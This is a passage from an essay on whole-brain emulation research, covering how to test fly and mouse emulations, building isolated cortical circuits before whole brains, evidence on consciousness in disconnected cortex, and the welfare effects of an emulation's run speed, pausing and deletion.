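The sphinx is not an exact test of Eon's method. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas the company's post describes hand-set mappings and controllers trained by imitation. Brunton's team had also not run the obvious controls. eLife has since published the preprint with reviews, and one reviewer asked the team to replace the worm's connectome with a random or shuffled network. Another pointed out that crawling and walking are both rhythmic, so the trained network might have used a real rhythm in the worm's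 circuits. That objection seems fair, but it also means that walking is a poor test of a brain model.

Later work makes the missing nerve cord look more important. In June 2026 Nature published a connectome of a fly's brain and nerve cord together. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, neurons that control a body part mostly receive their strongest connections from sensory neurons in the same part, and the central brain only weakly influences these local loops. The connectome team inferred this from anatomy and simulated signals, and still has to confirm it with experiments. If they are right, much of what generates a fly's behaviour lies in the parts that Eon replaced with ready-made controllers.

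The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, and that it had not released the code that connects its fly brain to a body. Eon would be moving on from an emulated fly that performs a handful of behaviours and cannot learn.

### Four tests, and how a bad model can pass them

A reviewer needs more than a video to decide whether a team is ready to move to the next species. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025), who work at Carboncopies, recommend testing both the network's activity and the behaviour it produces. They define fidelity as how closely an emulation corresponds to the original, so an emulation that outperforms the original can be less faithful to it. For example, they say that an emulation of a person with dyslexia should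 have dyslexia too. By the same standard, a virtual fly that finds food faster than any real fly is a bad emulation.

Linssen and Koene acknowledge that no standard set of tests exists and that nobody knows what score would be good enough. Two comparisons could replace a fixed pass mark. The model should do clearly better than the same model with shuffled wiring, and it should predict a fly's responses nearly as well as another fly's responses do. The team should also stop adjusting the model before anyone tests it.

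The most obvious test is whether the model predicts recordings that the team didn't use to fit it, but a model can do this without being an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues describe work by Quilee Simeon and others, who trained general-purpose artificial neural networks on the first half of each recording from 284 worms and tested them on the second half. The best networks predicted activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. They weren't designed to copy the worm's neurons, so they would count as simulations and not emulations. Prediction may also have been easier because neural activity often changes slowly and both halves of a recording come from the same animal in similar conditions.

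Holding out whole animals and situations would be a more demanding test. For instance, the team could fit the model to walking flies and test it on feeding flies. Linssen and Koene list several features to compare, including firing rates, the gaps between spikes, and how closely neurons fire together. Slow recordings miss some of these. The software can also distort them, because time steps that are too long make the simulated neurons fire in artificial synchrony. A reviewer can check for this by asking the team to repeat a few runs with shorter steps.

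Silencing or stimulating particular neurons tests cause and effect more directly, because a model that has learned only which activity patterns usually follow one another will often mispredict the results. But most interventions do very little, so a model can score well by predicting no effect, as the 87% figure for the fly shows. Reviewers should therefore check separately how many of the real effects the model predicted and how many effects it predicted that did not occur.

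The choice of interventions also matters. Shiu and colleagues found that silencing one neuron in their model usually made the most difference when the taste of sugar was weak. With a strong taste, other neurons could apparently make up for the silenced one. A team that used only strong stimuli would see few effects in either the model or the animal, so agreement between the two would show little about the wiring. Weak stimuli, or silencing several neurons at once, would be a harder test.

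Behaviour that the team didn't use to fit the model is stronger evidence than behaviour it trained the model to produce. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used deep reinforcement learning to train a network with the fly's wiring, which then controlled a virtual body well in various kinds of movement. This shows that such a network can learn to move a fly's body, but the real brain might do it differently. Behaviour left out of the fitting can also mislead if it depends mostly on the body. The team should keep the body the same and replace the brain with a shuffled connectome, a random network and a simple script. If the fly still behaves normally, the test provides no evidence about the brain.

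The tasks should also offer more than one reasonable choice, such as whether to cross a bitter patch to reach sugar, and some should not depend on rhythmic movement. Carboncopies Foundation would also look inside the model, for example to see whether its internal compass, the activity that tracks a fly's heading, works as it does in a living fly. One of the sphinx's reviewers asked how the team could have known that its model was meaningless if they hadn't built it to be. These controls and internal checks are probably the best available answer, although they might still miss a model that is wrong in a less obvious way.

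A model with frozen synapses can't pass a test of learning, so the model by Shiu and colleagues would fail, as would Eon's fly, which is built on it. A team could add a rule that lets synapses change, but it might then adjust the rule until the fly learned one particular association. The learning could also happen outside the emulated brain, as it did in the sphinx, where only the artificial network between the brain and the body learned and the worm's connectome stayed fixed.

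To guard against this, the team should freeze everything outside the brain and check that the memory depends on the same neurons as in a real fly. The model should also learn associations that the team didn't use to set the rule, and forget them at a realistic rate.

Testing for learning poses a welfare risk that the other tests don't. Learning to avoid harm in a flexible way is one of the eight criteria for pain, so a model that can learn may be more likely to suffer than one that can't. It makes sense to leave this test until the model has passed the others, and to teach the fly with sugar instead of electric shocks.

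Control runs also carry risk, because a shuffled connectome is a deliberately damaged brain of the kind that worried Metzinger. A hundred such runs are much easier to justify in flies than in mice, so there is good reason to find out at the fly stage which tests can be used to distinguish a good model from a bad one.

Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient, so a fly emulation that passed all four could still be a poor copy. That's less of a problem here than it would be for someone who wanted to upload a person, because the reviewer is deciding whether more work on flies would save enough mouse runs, and a model can have faults that don't affect the answer.

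### How much the worm should hold up other work

Forty years after White's group published the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans, nobody can reproduce everything the worm does in an emulation. One reading is that teams shouldn't move on to animals with larger brains until they can. If the worm's 300 neurons are too hard to emulate, attempts to emulate a mouse will probably fail many times, and an emulated mouse is much more likely to suffer than an emulated worm.

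Alternatively, worms may be an unusually bad guide. Their neurons rely mostly on graded signals, and their constant wriggling makes individual cells hard to track. A commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests that in a very small nervous system each neuron has a specialised job, so a model has to get every one right. In larger brains, neurons would be more interchangeable, and the wiring would determine more of the behaviour. The fly model's success with one simple kind of neuron fits this idea, though feeding is a well-studied reflex and may be one of the easier behaviours to predict.

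Another commenter replies that brains tolerate small random errors much better than systematic ones. A tiny dose of LSD can change a person's whole experience because it affects the same kind of signalling throughout the brain. A model that leaves out a signalling pathway might therefore work well until that pathway matters, and then fail completely.

Lack of data and effort probably explains much of the delay. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the early projects began before anyone could record or control enough of the worm's neurons. Researchers first used light to control neurons in worms in 2005, and even now they can record from only about half of the nervous system at once. No dedicated organisation has tried to collect all the necessary data in one programme. So the slow progress doesn't show that worms are impossible, or even especially difficult, to emulate.

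Waiting for a finished worm emulation before starting on flies would be a mistake. Researchers can learn things about spiking neurons from fly emulations that they mostly can't learn from worm emulations, and on the median estimates the expected harm of a fly run is small. Fish call for more caution because a fish run carries more expected harm, but an unfinished worm emulation is not much of a reason to delay work on fish either.

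The worm results are a reason for caution about mice, because Usnea seems to depend on signalling outside the synapses in flies as well as worms, and The Transmitter reports that researchers have found mismatches between anatomical and functional maps in both animals. Before moving to mice, a team should at least know how often its fly model fails for this reason and whether adding neuropeptides corrects the failures.

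There is also a practical reason to be strict before moving from flies to mice. Researchers can record from about a million neurons in a mouse at once, roughly 1% of its brain, so a mouse team will have to infer how most of the neurons behave from their structure alone, and it won't be able to check most of those guesses directly. A fly team can make those checks. It could write down its method for turning a connectome into a working model, apply it to a fly whose data wasn't used to develop the method, and see whether the model passes without further adjustment. If the method needs retuning for each fly, the team should expect to need many more runs for each mouse.

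## Building isolated circuits and slices before whole brains

After a team has learned what it can from flies, it could emulate a piece of a mouse brain before attempting a whole one. The piece could be a cortical column (a block of cortex about half a millimetre across that runs through all its layers), a slice of the hippocampus, or the sensory pathway from the whiskers to the cortex. The team would then build neighbouring pieces, and connect two of them only when each works by itself.

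Faults are easier to find in a circuit of 30,000 neurons than in a brain of 70 million, and an isolated circuit is probably less likely to feel anything than a whole brain. But as with the fly runs, circuit runs are worth doing only if they prevent more expected harm than they cause. Whether they do depends on how likely an isolated circuit is to be sentient and how much of the work the team can still use after joining the parts.

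The plan already has some support in the field. The report of the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a project called "Simple Set of Neurons", which came second when the attendees voted on what to fund. Its members wanted to find the simplest system they could upload, which might be a simulated network, a set of cells, a slice or a very small organism. They would check whether the upload had captured a memory, work out what was missing, and move on to more complex systems. The team would know all the parameters of a simulated network, unlike those of living tissue, so it could check whether its method recovers the right ones.

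A longer summary in the same report, called "Minimum Emulation NextUp", estimates that the work would cost $550,000 with a partner laboratory, or just under $1 million plus building costs without one. A proof of concept might take a year. The $2,000 prize was enough to pay someone to write the experimental specification. The main purpose was to show that uploading is feasible, though the summary also mentions ethical risks.

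### Taking a circuit out of a brain

The team draws a boundary through a connectome and keeps all the neurons inside it and the synapses between them. This cuts every axon that enters from outside, so the team has to replace the missing signals by replaying spikes recorded from the real inputs or by generating random activity with similar statistics. The team then compares the circuit's activity with recordings from living tissue.

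Those recordings can come from a slice in a dish or from a living animal. A slice in a dish lacks outside connections, as an emulated slice does, so a team can compare the two without inventing any inputs. The hippocampus suits this well because much of its main chain of connections survives when a technician cuts it crosswise. Recordings from a living animal show what the circuit does in normal use, but how well the emulation matches them depends partly on how well the team has imitated the rest of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues treat it as an open question whether anyone can faithfully emulate a region such as the cortex or cerebellum in isolation.

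### A piece of rat cortex

The best-known attempt is the Blue Brain Project's model of the cortex that handles touch from a young rat's hind limb, described in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015). The team recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices, of which they could classify 2,052 by shape and reconstructed 1,009 in three dimensions. From these they modelled a block of 0.29 cubic millimetres with about 31,000 neurons of 55 shapes, joined by about 8 million connections and 37 million synapses.

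No one had a connectome of this tissue, so the modellers estimated its wiring. *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity* describes an algorithm that found places where axons and dendrites came close together, then kept enough of these contacts to match what anatomists had measured. The modellers also estimated the input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex. According to *In silico voltage-sensitive dye imaging reveals the emergent dynamics of cortical populations*, they took the density of this input from the neighbouring area that serves the whiskers.

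Markram and colleagues report that the model reproduced a range of experiments on slices and living animals, although they had not tuned it to do so. Its neurons could also switch sharply between firing together and firing more independently. This is a good result for a circuit built from sparse data. But the model describes a typical young rat rather than a particular one, so it is a composite, like Emma in Bradley and Saad's thought experiment.

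In January 2026, Isbister, Ecker and colleagues published *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, which describes a much larger successor, a model of eight neighbouring touch areas with 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses. When they first ran it, none of the neurons fired, because they were missing so much input from the rest of the brain. The team estimated that the whole model was missing about twice as many synapses as it included. They estimated that a cluster of seven columns was missing about seven times as many as it included, so each neuron there had on average only about an eighth of its synapses.

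The team made up for this by adding a fluctuating conductance to every cell body, which imitates the combined effect of thousands of distant synapses. The fluctuation follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, whose standard form is

*dg = −(g − μ)/τ · dt + σ√(2/τ) · dW*

Here *g* is the added conductance. The first term pulls it back towards its average, *μ*, over a time of roughly *τ*. The random term, *dW*, keeps pushing it away, and *σ* sets the size of the fluctuations. The excitatory and inhibitory neurons in each layer needed their own averages. To get realistic activity, the team adjusted only nine of these averages and one setting for the noise. It had already set the strength of each type of synapse from recordings of pairs of neurons, and it kept those values during this tuning.

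This kept the tuning short. The first calibration of the seven-column cluster took five rounds of ten runs, each run lasting 6.5 seconds of subjective time, for a total of less than six minutes. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* reports about 212,000 neurons in the cluster, more than in a fly's whole brain.

Isbister and colleagues then imitated the flick of a whisker by replaying spike times recorded from the thalamus. They tried 72 combinations of settings, and 21 gave responses with roughly the right timing in each layer. Using one of those 21, they repeated three more complicated experiments. In one, other researchers had silenced layer 4 of the cortex in mice and found that responses in the layers above became weaker. The same happened in the model. The team also cut only the model's connections from layer 4 to the layers above, which nobody can do in a living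 mouse, and the result was almost identical.

Some of the comparisons failed. In mice, one class of inhibitory neuron responds differently to strong and weak visual contrast, but the team found no such neurons in the model. This mismatch is hard to interpret because the mouse data came from visual cortex and the model is of rat touch cortex. For the same reason, the successful comparisons are better evidence for the model's general behaviour than for its details.

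### Adding rules from a mouse connectome

A connectome can replace some of the guesswork about wiring. The MICrONS project used electron microscopes to map about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. Isbister and colleagues built a second version of their rat model that follows some of the rules other researchers had found in this map, though they didn't copy a circuit directly from the map. In this version, one group of inhibitory neurons connects mostly near the cell bodies of its targets, and another connects mainly to other inhibitory neurons.

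In the model, the new wiring made inhibitory neurons inhibit one another more strongly, so they needed more artificial input to reach realistic firing rates. It also made excitatory neurons in the upper layers respond more strongly to a stimulus and those in the deeper layers respond more weakly.

A model of a mouse cortical column built only from general wiring rules is still some distance from an emulation of a particular mouse's column. To build an emulation, a team would also have to take the individual connections from the wiring map, as Shiu and colleagues did for the fly. Schons mentions a model of a column in mouse visual cortex with 50,000 neurons, and says that so far only models of single regions exist for mice.

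### Whether an isolated circuit could feel

In 2020 Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether there might be "islands of awareness", pieces of brain that have experiences but receive no sensory input and can't move anything. Such experiences might resemble dreams. An emulated column with no body would be such an island if it had any experiences.

Some people with severe epilepsy already live with a large piece of isolated cortex. In an operation called hemispherotomy, surgeons disconnect a damaged hemisphere, or a large part of it, from the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The isolated cortex receives no sensory input, except for smell in some patients.

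Bayne, Seth and Massimini later helped study ten children who had this surgery. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) compares scalp electrode recordings made before the operation with ones made about seven months to three years after it. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and the rear part of one in the other three. All the children were awake during the recordings.

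After surgery, large waves of fewer than two cycles per second appeared over the disconnected cortex. The team also measured how steeply the signal's power falls from slow to fast rhythms, because the fall is steeper in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. Over the disconnected cortex, the fall became steeper in all ten children. In a comparison with 44 healthy children, the disconnected side matched the deeper stages of non-REM sleep, while the other side matched wakefulness.

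The healthy hemisphere had also lost its links to the damaged one, but it had kept its links to the thalamus and brainstem (which joins the brain to the spinal cord and includes the midbrain), and its activity didn't slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues therefore think that the slow waves come mainly from losing input from below the cortex. They cautiously conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced. However, people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, have prominent slow waves while conscious. In a recent survey of sleepers, about 70% of reports from the deepest stage of sleep described no experience, but a sizeable minority did describe some. Scalp electrodes can also miss a small region that is more awake than its surroundings.

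Evidence from brain scans is more ambiguous. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) reports scans of two children in whom activity in the isolated hemisphere was like that of minimally conscious patients. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) reports scans of 26 patients, eight of whom had an isolated hemisphere intact enough to analyse. In those eight, activity across a network of regions involved in daydreaming and remembering still rose and fell together, much as it did in 24 healthy people, but the usual opposition between this network and other regions was weaker.

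Bauer and colleagues regard this network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Activity in its regions can also stay synchronized during deep sleep and anaesthesia, so the slow waves are stronger evidence against awareness than the scans are for it. A better test might be to stimulate the isolated cortex directly and calculate its perturbational complexity index, which measures how varied and widespread the response is.

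The evidence from these patients is fairly reassuring about a circuit that a team runs with no outside input, but less so about the circuits modellers want to run. The patients' isolated cortex seems to be in a sleep-like state because it has lost its input from below, and Isbister's team added artificial input to make its circuit behave like cortex in a living animal. With noisier input, the model was closer to the cortex of awake animals than to that of anaesthetised ones. If a team did this to a whole emulated hemisphere, it would create an isolated cortex with waking activity, which none of these patients has. Nobody knows whether random input of this kind could support experience.

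An emulated circuit may also be a more plausible candidate for consciousness than tissue grown in a dish. Colombo and colleagues point out that some arguments against consciousness in neural organoids don't apply to a disconnected hemisphere, because the hemisphere developed in a brain that had a body and an environment. Those arguments don't apply to a circuit copied from an adult mouse either, for the same reason.

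### What theories of consciousness imply

Four kinds of theory differ on which pieces of brain could be conscious. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. Recurrent processing theory requires signals to flow back from later sensory areas to earlier ones. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly a system's parts affect one another as a unified whole. Midbrain theories, such as Björn Merker's 2007 theory, place the basis of experience in the upper brainstem.

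The theorists weren't writing about emulated circuits, so the entries in the table are inferences from their general claims.

| Theory | A single column | A cortex without a brainstem | A brainstem without a cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | No: there is nothing to broadcast to | Possible, if something keeps it active | Unlikely: the usual version needs the cortex |
| Recurrent processing | Unlikely, unless loops inside a column are enough | Possible, if feedback between sensory areas is active | Unlikely: the theory concerns sensory cortex |
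| Integrated information | Perhaps a little | Possible, but less so during slow waves | Perhaps a little |
| Midbrain | No | No | Possible |

A cortical column is the safest of the partial emulations. A cortex without a brainstem could be conscious according to three of the four theories, so a team shouldn't treat it as safe just because it lacks a body. Leading proponents of integrated information theory think consciousness depends on the hardware, so they would expect almost none in any emulation on an ordinary computer.

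The brainstem could be a risky early target, though a team might choose it because it is small. *Situational Understanding in the Human and the Machine* reviews evidence that some awareness survives without most of the cortex. Children born with hardly any cortex respond to objects in their hands, and animals can still learn a little after surgeons remove their cortex. Damage to certain parts of the midbrain and brainstem, however, abolishes awareness. Critics could reply that responding and learning don't prove that anyone feels anything, or that the brainstem may only keep the cortex active. But the second reply can't explain why children and animals with little or no cortex still respond, and it would be reckless to assume that an emulated brainstem is harmless.

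Even a circuit that feels something may not suffer. Touch cortex seems to register mostly where a sensation is and how strong it is, while the unpleasantness of pain depends more on other areas. A team can therefore lower the likely severity of any suffering by starting with touch or vision and emulating the pathways for pain and fear only when it needs them.

### What tests on separate parts can miss

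Artificial input can hide faults in a circuit. The two versions of the rat model have different wiring, yet the modellers could bring both to realistic firing rates by changing the strength of the noise. Realistic firing rates are therefore not evidence that the wiring is correct. A team that tunes the noise until its column looks right may have found noise that cancels out the column's mistakes, and those mistakes will reappear when the team replaces the noise with real neighbouring tissue.

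Isbister and colleagues found some evidence that the noise stands in for missing synapses, because the neuron types that needed the most added conductance were also missing the most synapses. A stricter check would be to build the neighbouring region, replace some of the noise with that region's output, and see whether the column still works without retuning.

Neuromodulators are harder to imitate. Much of the cortex's dopamine, for example, comes from small groups of cells in the midbrain, so an isolated column has no source of its own. Zanichelli and colleagues say that models still mostly leave neuromodulation out. A team could tune the column to one constant level of dopamine, but in an animal the level changes with rewards and surprises, which affects what the animal learns. The column could pass all its tests at the constant level and fail when the level changes. Brainstem signals also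 help keep the cortex awake, so adding them would make the emulation more accurate but could also make it more likely to be conscious.

Some faults appear only when the parts are connected in a loop. Two regions may each behave well on recorded input but, once connected, drive each other into something like a seizure. With some settings, all the neurons in the seven-column cluster fired in bursts together, which the team thought might resemble epilepsy.

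Joining the parts may also introduce sentience in a single step. Before the last connection, each part might have almost no chance of feeling anything. Afterwards the team has a whole emulated mouse brain with all its remaining faults, and the first joined runs are the most likely to go wrong.

Whether building circuits first reduces expected harm depends on how many whole-brain runs it replaces and how much harm each circuit run carries. Suppose one team builds a mouse brain all at once and needs 5,000 whole-brain runs, each with an expected harm of 1. Another team does 50,000 circuit runs first and then needs only 500 whole-brain runs. If a circuit run carries a thousandth of the expected harm of a whole-brain run, the second team's total is 550. If the circuit tests miss so much that the team still needs 4,000 whole-brain runs, its total is 4,050, which is not much better than the first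 team's 5,000. If a circuit run carries a tenth of the expected harm, the circuit runs alone add as much as the first team's whole project.

### Joining the riskiest connections last

A team can choose the order in which it connects the parts so that it does most of its testing before the connections that matter most in these theories. For the mouse's sense of touch, the order might be:

1. Emulate a slice of touch cortex with no background input, and compare it with a living slice.
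2. Emulate a full column, with noise and recorded signals from the thalamus.
3. Add neighbouring columns until the model covers one sensory area.
4. Emulate the relevant part of the thalamus and connect it to the cortex in the forward direction only.
5. Emulate each small group of dopamine-releasing cells separately, and save its output to replay into the cortex.
6. Add a second sensory area, again with forward connections only.
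7. Turn on the feedback connections between the sensory areas and between the cortex and the thalamus.
8. Add the frontal areas and the long-range connections that could broadcast information across the cortex.
9. Assemble the rest of the midbrain and brainstem, and connect them to the cortex and a simulated body.

Before step 7, the team can test a feedback connection by recording spikes from the later area in a living mouse and replaying them into the emulated earlier area. The connection then carries realistic signals, but the earlier area can't affect the signals it receives. A recurrent processing theorist would probably not count this as the kind of feedback needed for consciousness, because there is no loop.

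In this order, the theories give little reason to expect sentience before step 7, except that integrated information might build up gradually as the circuit grows. Step 7 adds feedback between sensory areas, step 8 makes a global workspace possible, and only step 9 meets the conditions for midbrain theories. A team that finds the midbrain theories most convincing could do a lot of work on the cortex before step 9 with little concern. A team that favours recurrent processing should be much more careful from step 7 onwards.

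To limit the number of later runs, the team should fix the parameters of each part before joining it to another, as Isbister's team did with its synapses. Otherwise, each new connection would give the team a reason to retune everything. The team will face some pressure to relax this rule, because retuning the whole brain is often the quickest way to make a failed test pass. If a joined model fails, the team should first separate the parts again and look for the fault in each one. Some faults will appear only when the parts are connected in a loop, and the team will have to accept some runs of the joined model to find them.

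The team could try this method on the fly before using it on a mouse. It already has the fly's full connectome, so it could divide the brain into pieces, tune each with artificial input, join them, and compare the result with a model built as a whole. This would show how many faults the separate tests miss, and how many runs it takes to fix them after joining. If pieces that worked separately usually failed once joined, the team would have much less reason to do thousands of runs on mouse columns.

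## Setting the speed, pauses and length of test runs

A team testing a single column or a whole fly brain has to decide how fast to run the emulation and when to stop. Running it slowly is not a precaution in itself, because a slow run contains as much subjective time as a fast run that simulates the same period.

Four choices affect how much happens inside an emulation during an hour in the laboratory:

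- Running slowly means that each subjective second takes many seconds on the clock.
- Pausing means computing no further steps and keeping a saved state, so that the run can continue later.
- Time-slicing means letting many emulations take turns on one machine.
- Keeping runs short means ending each one as soon as it has answered its question.

Only shorter runs reduce the amount of experience that a test requires. Slower runs, pauses and time-slicing can at most limit how much an emulation goes through before someone deals with a problem.

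### What slowness changes

The speed factor is the number of subjective seconds that pass per second of clock time, so

*clock time = subjective time ÷ speed factor*

A test that needs ten subjective minutes takes 20 hours at 1/120 of real-time speed and two minutes at five times real-time speed. If the emulation is in pain throughout, the computer simulates the same ten minutes of painful brain activity in both cases.

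Speed matters more when something goes wrong. Suppose an alarm sounds and a researcher takes 60 seconds to stop the run. In that time the emulations go through

*exposure before intervention = copies × speed factor × reaction time*

| Speed factor | Clock time for a ten-minute test | Subjective time per copy in a 60-second delay | Total for 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/120 | 20 hours | half a second | about 8 minutes |
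| 1 | 10 minutes | 1 minute | about 17 hours |
| 5 | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | about 83 hours |

This formula counts only the time after the alarm sounds. If the monitoring software needs ten subjective seconds of activity to recognise a seizure, the emulation goes through those ten seconds at any speed. The total is then 10.5 subjective seconds at 1/120 of real time and 310 at five times real time, so running slowly still helps, but much less than in the table.

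The length of the run also limits how long any copy can suffer. A one-minute run at five times real time ends in 12 seconds, before anyone can react, but each copy goes through at most one simulated minute.

Time-slicing spreads exposure across emulations without reducing the total. Suppose 100 emulations share a machine that can run one of them in real time. If the machine switches between them every few milliseconds, each advances at 1/100 of real time, so a 60-second delay exposes each one to 0.6 seconds. The total is still 60 seconds, the same as for a single emulation running in real time. If each turn lasts an hour, the running emulation goes through all 60 seconds. Time-slicing also makes it easy to run more emulations than the team can watch.

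### How fast current models run

The largest brain models run slowly because the hardware can't run them faster. According to *K computer is unleashed for largest neuronal network simulation ever* (2014), a Japanese and German team needed 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in a network of 1.73 billion neurons, a speed factor of 1/2,400.

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022; journal version 2024) describes a network of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses running on 14,012 GPUs. The network's neurons are as simple as those in the fly model by Shiu and colleagues, and it doesn't reproduce any individual's synapses, so it is a simulation and not an emulation. One second of activity took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired seven times a second on average, and about 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. The often useful figure of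 1/120 of real-time speed therefore applies to the slowest case.

Heavy firing slows the computer down, so the speed factor can change during a run. A team should therefore measure subjective time by counting simulation steps rather than estimating it from the clock. An unexpected slowdown might also give early warning of a seizure.

Smaller models already run much faster. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists a simulation of 65 billion neurons that ran 388 times slower than real time, and a model of a cat-sized cerebellum, with a billion neurons, that ran in real time in 2019. A whole mouse brain has less than a tenth as many neurons as the cerebellum model. However, the cerebellum's wiring is unusually regular, and more detailed neurons need more computing. The Allen Institute describes a mouse cortex model on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku with just 9 million neurons, each modelled biophysically.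 Still, a team can't count on its hardware to keep a simple mouse model slow, and certainly not a fly model that runs on a gaming computer. It would have to slow these models down on purpose, which would make its test runs take longer.

Researchers who slow an emulation would also have to slow its surroundings. At 1/120 of real time, an emulation watching the laboratory through a camera would see a 20-minute visit pass in ten seconds. A simulated world can run at the emulation's own speed, but a human emulation may want to talk to people outside. Gizmodo raises the possibility of "time-rate rights", under which a human emulation could insist on running in real time for this reason.

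### Whether subjective time is what counts

So far the arithmetic has assumed that ten subjective minutes of pain are equally bad at any speed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, state the principle that subjective duration is what counts where the duration of an experience matters morally in itself. They ask how long an uploaded criminal should serve of a four-year sentence, since four years of clock time would be 4,000 subjective years for an upload running a thousand times faster than a brain. They also ask whether it is more urgent to relieve the pain of a fast AI than that of a human, since the AI goes through more pain for each second of delay. The principle implies that it is, other things being equal, but they say they don't argue for it.

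Subjective time is different from how long something seems to last. A stimulant can make an hour feel longer, but the brain's basic processing probably still runs at about its usual speed. But changing an emulation's speed factor changes the rate of all its processing. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that running the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience.

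The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2025) disputes this in *Welfare and Felt Duration*. He argues that no known account of subjective duration clearly makes it matter for its own sake. One theory is that an event feels longer when more conscious thoughts accompany it, but it's hard to see why a pain should be worse just because thoughts move faster during it. Another theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer when it contains more of them. Extra frames might make a pain worse if they left fewer painless gaps, but then the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time.

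Mogensen argues, in *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, that two pains can be indistinguishable to the person feeling them and still not be equally bad. This challenges the common view that the speed of the computer can't affect how bad a simulated pain is, because the simulated person couldn't tell the difference. For example, a steady pain that lasts two seconds is surely worse than one that lasts one second, even though we can pair each instant *t* of the shorter pain with an instant 2*t* of the longer one that feels exactly the same.

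This reply doesn't seem decisive. In a living brain, a two-second pain involves about twice as much neural activity as a one-second pain, which might be why it seems worse. A slowed emulation goes through the same activity over a longer period, so our intuitions about ordinary pains may not apply to it. But if Mogensen is right that clock time could be what matters, running an emulation slowly might do great harm. On that view, ten subjective minutes of pain at 1/120 speed would be as bad as 20 hours of pain at normal speed.

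A commenter on Mogensen's summary objects that lowering a processor's clock speed only lengthens the wait between steps, and that this wait should matter no more than a period of unconsciousness. The objection is most convincing if the team slows an emulation by adding idle time between steps. It is less clear that it applies to a huge model that runs slowly because the machine is busy the whole time. Each neuron waits while the processor updates millions of others, but the system as a whole never stops. Another commenter suggests that experience might consist of very short moments of equal length, in which case running an emulation at half speed would double the number of moments and the total suffering.

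An example shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose a team gives 90% credence to subjective time and 10% to clock time, and treats the two as equal for an emulation in real time. The test of ten subjective minutes then counts as 129 minutes at 1/120 speed (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,200), ten minutes in real time and 9.2 minutes at five times real time. A delay of 60 clock seconds before an emergency stop, however, counts for more at higher speeds: about 6.5 seconds at 1/120, 60 in real time and 276 at five times real time.

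Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to average across moral views like this. Even so, a team with modest doubts about subjective time has some reason to run familiar, low-risk tests in real time and save slow running for new models that it may have to stop quickly.

Short runs are less disputed, because halving the length of a run halves both its subjective time and its clock time. Mogensen also gives some credence to the view that neither kind of duration is fundamental and that longer pains are worse for some other reason, but a shorter pain would normally be better on that view too.

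### Pausing, storing and deleting

During a pause the computer calculates nothing, so the emulation presumably experiences nothing. Bostrom and Shulman compare a person's survival as an emulation to regaining consciousness after a coma, and the comparison fits a paused emulation at least as well. A pause can still harm someone with plans or relationships. A human emulation paused for ten years may lose friends and miss things it cared about. An emulated fly has much less to lose, and probably nothing if its simulated surroundings stop at the same moment.

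If an emulation is in pain when the team pauses it, it will still be in pain when the run resumes, because the run continues from the saved state. A pause therefore reduces suffering only if the team repairs the model, shortens the rest of the run or decides not to resume.

A saved state that nobody runs is only a description, like a connectome, and can't feel anything. The main worry is what someone might do with it later. Chomanski discusses how vulnerable emulations are to anyone who can erase them, copy them or return them to a save point. In one of his thought experiments, a genie offers Balthasar the chance to create a child, along with a device that gives him complete control over the child's brain. Chomanski thinks accepting is permissible in a world where everyone reliably acts justly, but not in one where people enjoy cruelty. Real laboratories are somewhere in between, so he puts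 more weight on institutions than on individuals' good intentions. For saved states, that would mean encryption, a record of who opens each file, and a rule that nobody can start a run alone.

Indefinite storage avoids some of the difficulties of deletion. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's worry that, if we may not withdraw life support from a biological patient, we may not switch off an emulation with the same condition. Laboratories could end up supporting many emulated "patients" with no realistic hope of a cure. A saved state needs far less support than a running emulation, and someone might be able to repair it one day. But if nobody ever runs it again, the emulation gets no more life than if the team had deleted it. BioEdge also mentions that emulations might claim a right to be run from time to time.

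Storage is therefore better than deletion only if a good future run is likely enough to outweigh the risk of a bad one. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the states of early advanced AIs so that people can benefit them later, once strict safety measures are no longer needed. A team could do the same for a human emulation coherent enough to have wishes about its future, after asking what it wants. Deletion seems reasonable for a badly broken mouse model that nobody expects to repair, though someone who thinks that ending an animal's life deprives it of something valuable will want more evidence that repair is hopeless. A team that stores either kind of emulation should decide who will look after the files if the project loses its funding, because neglected files can be lost or sold to someone less careful.

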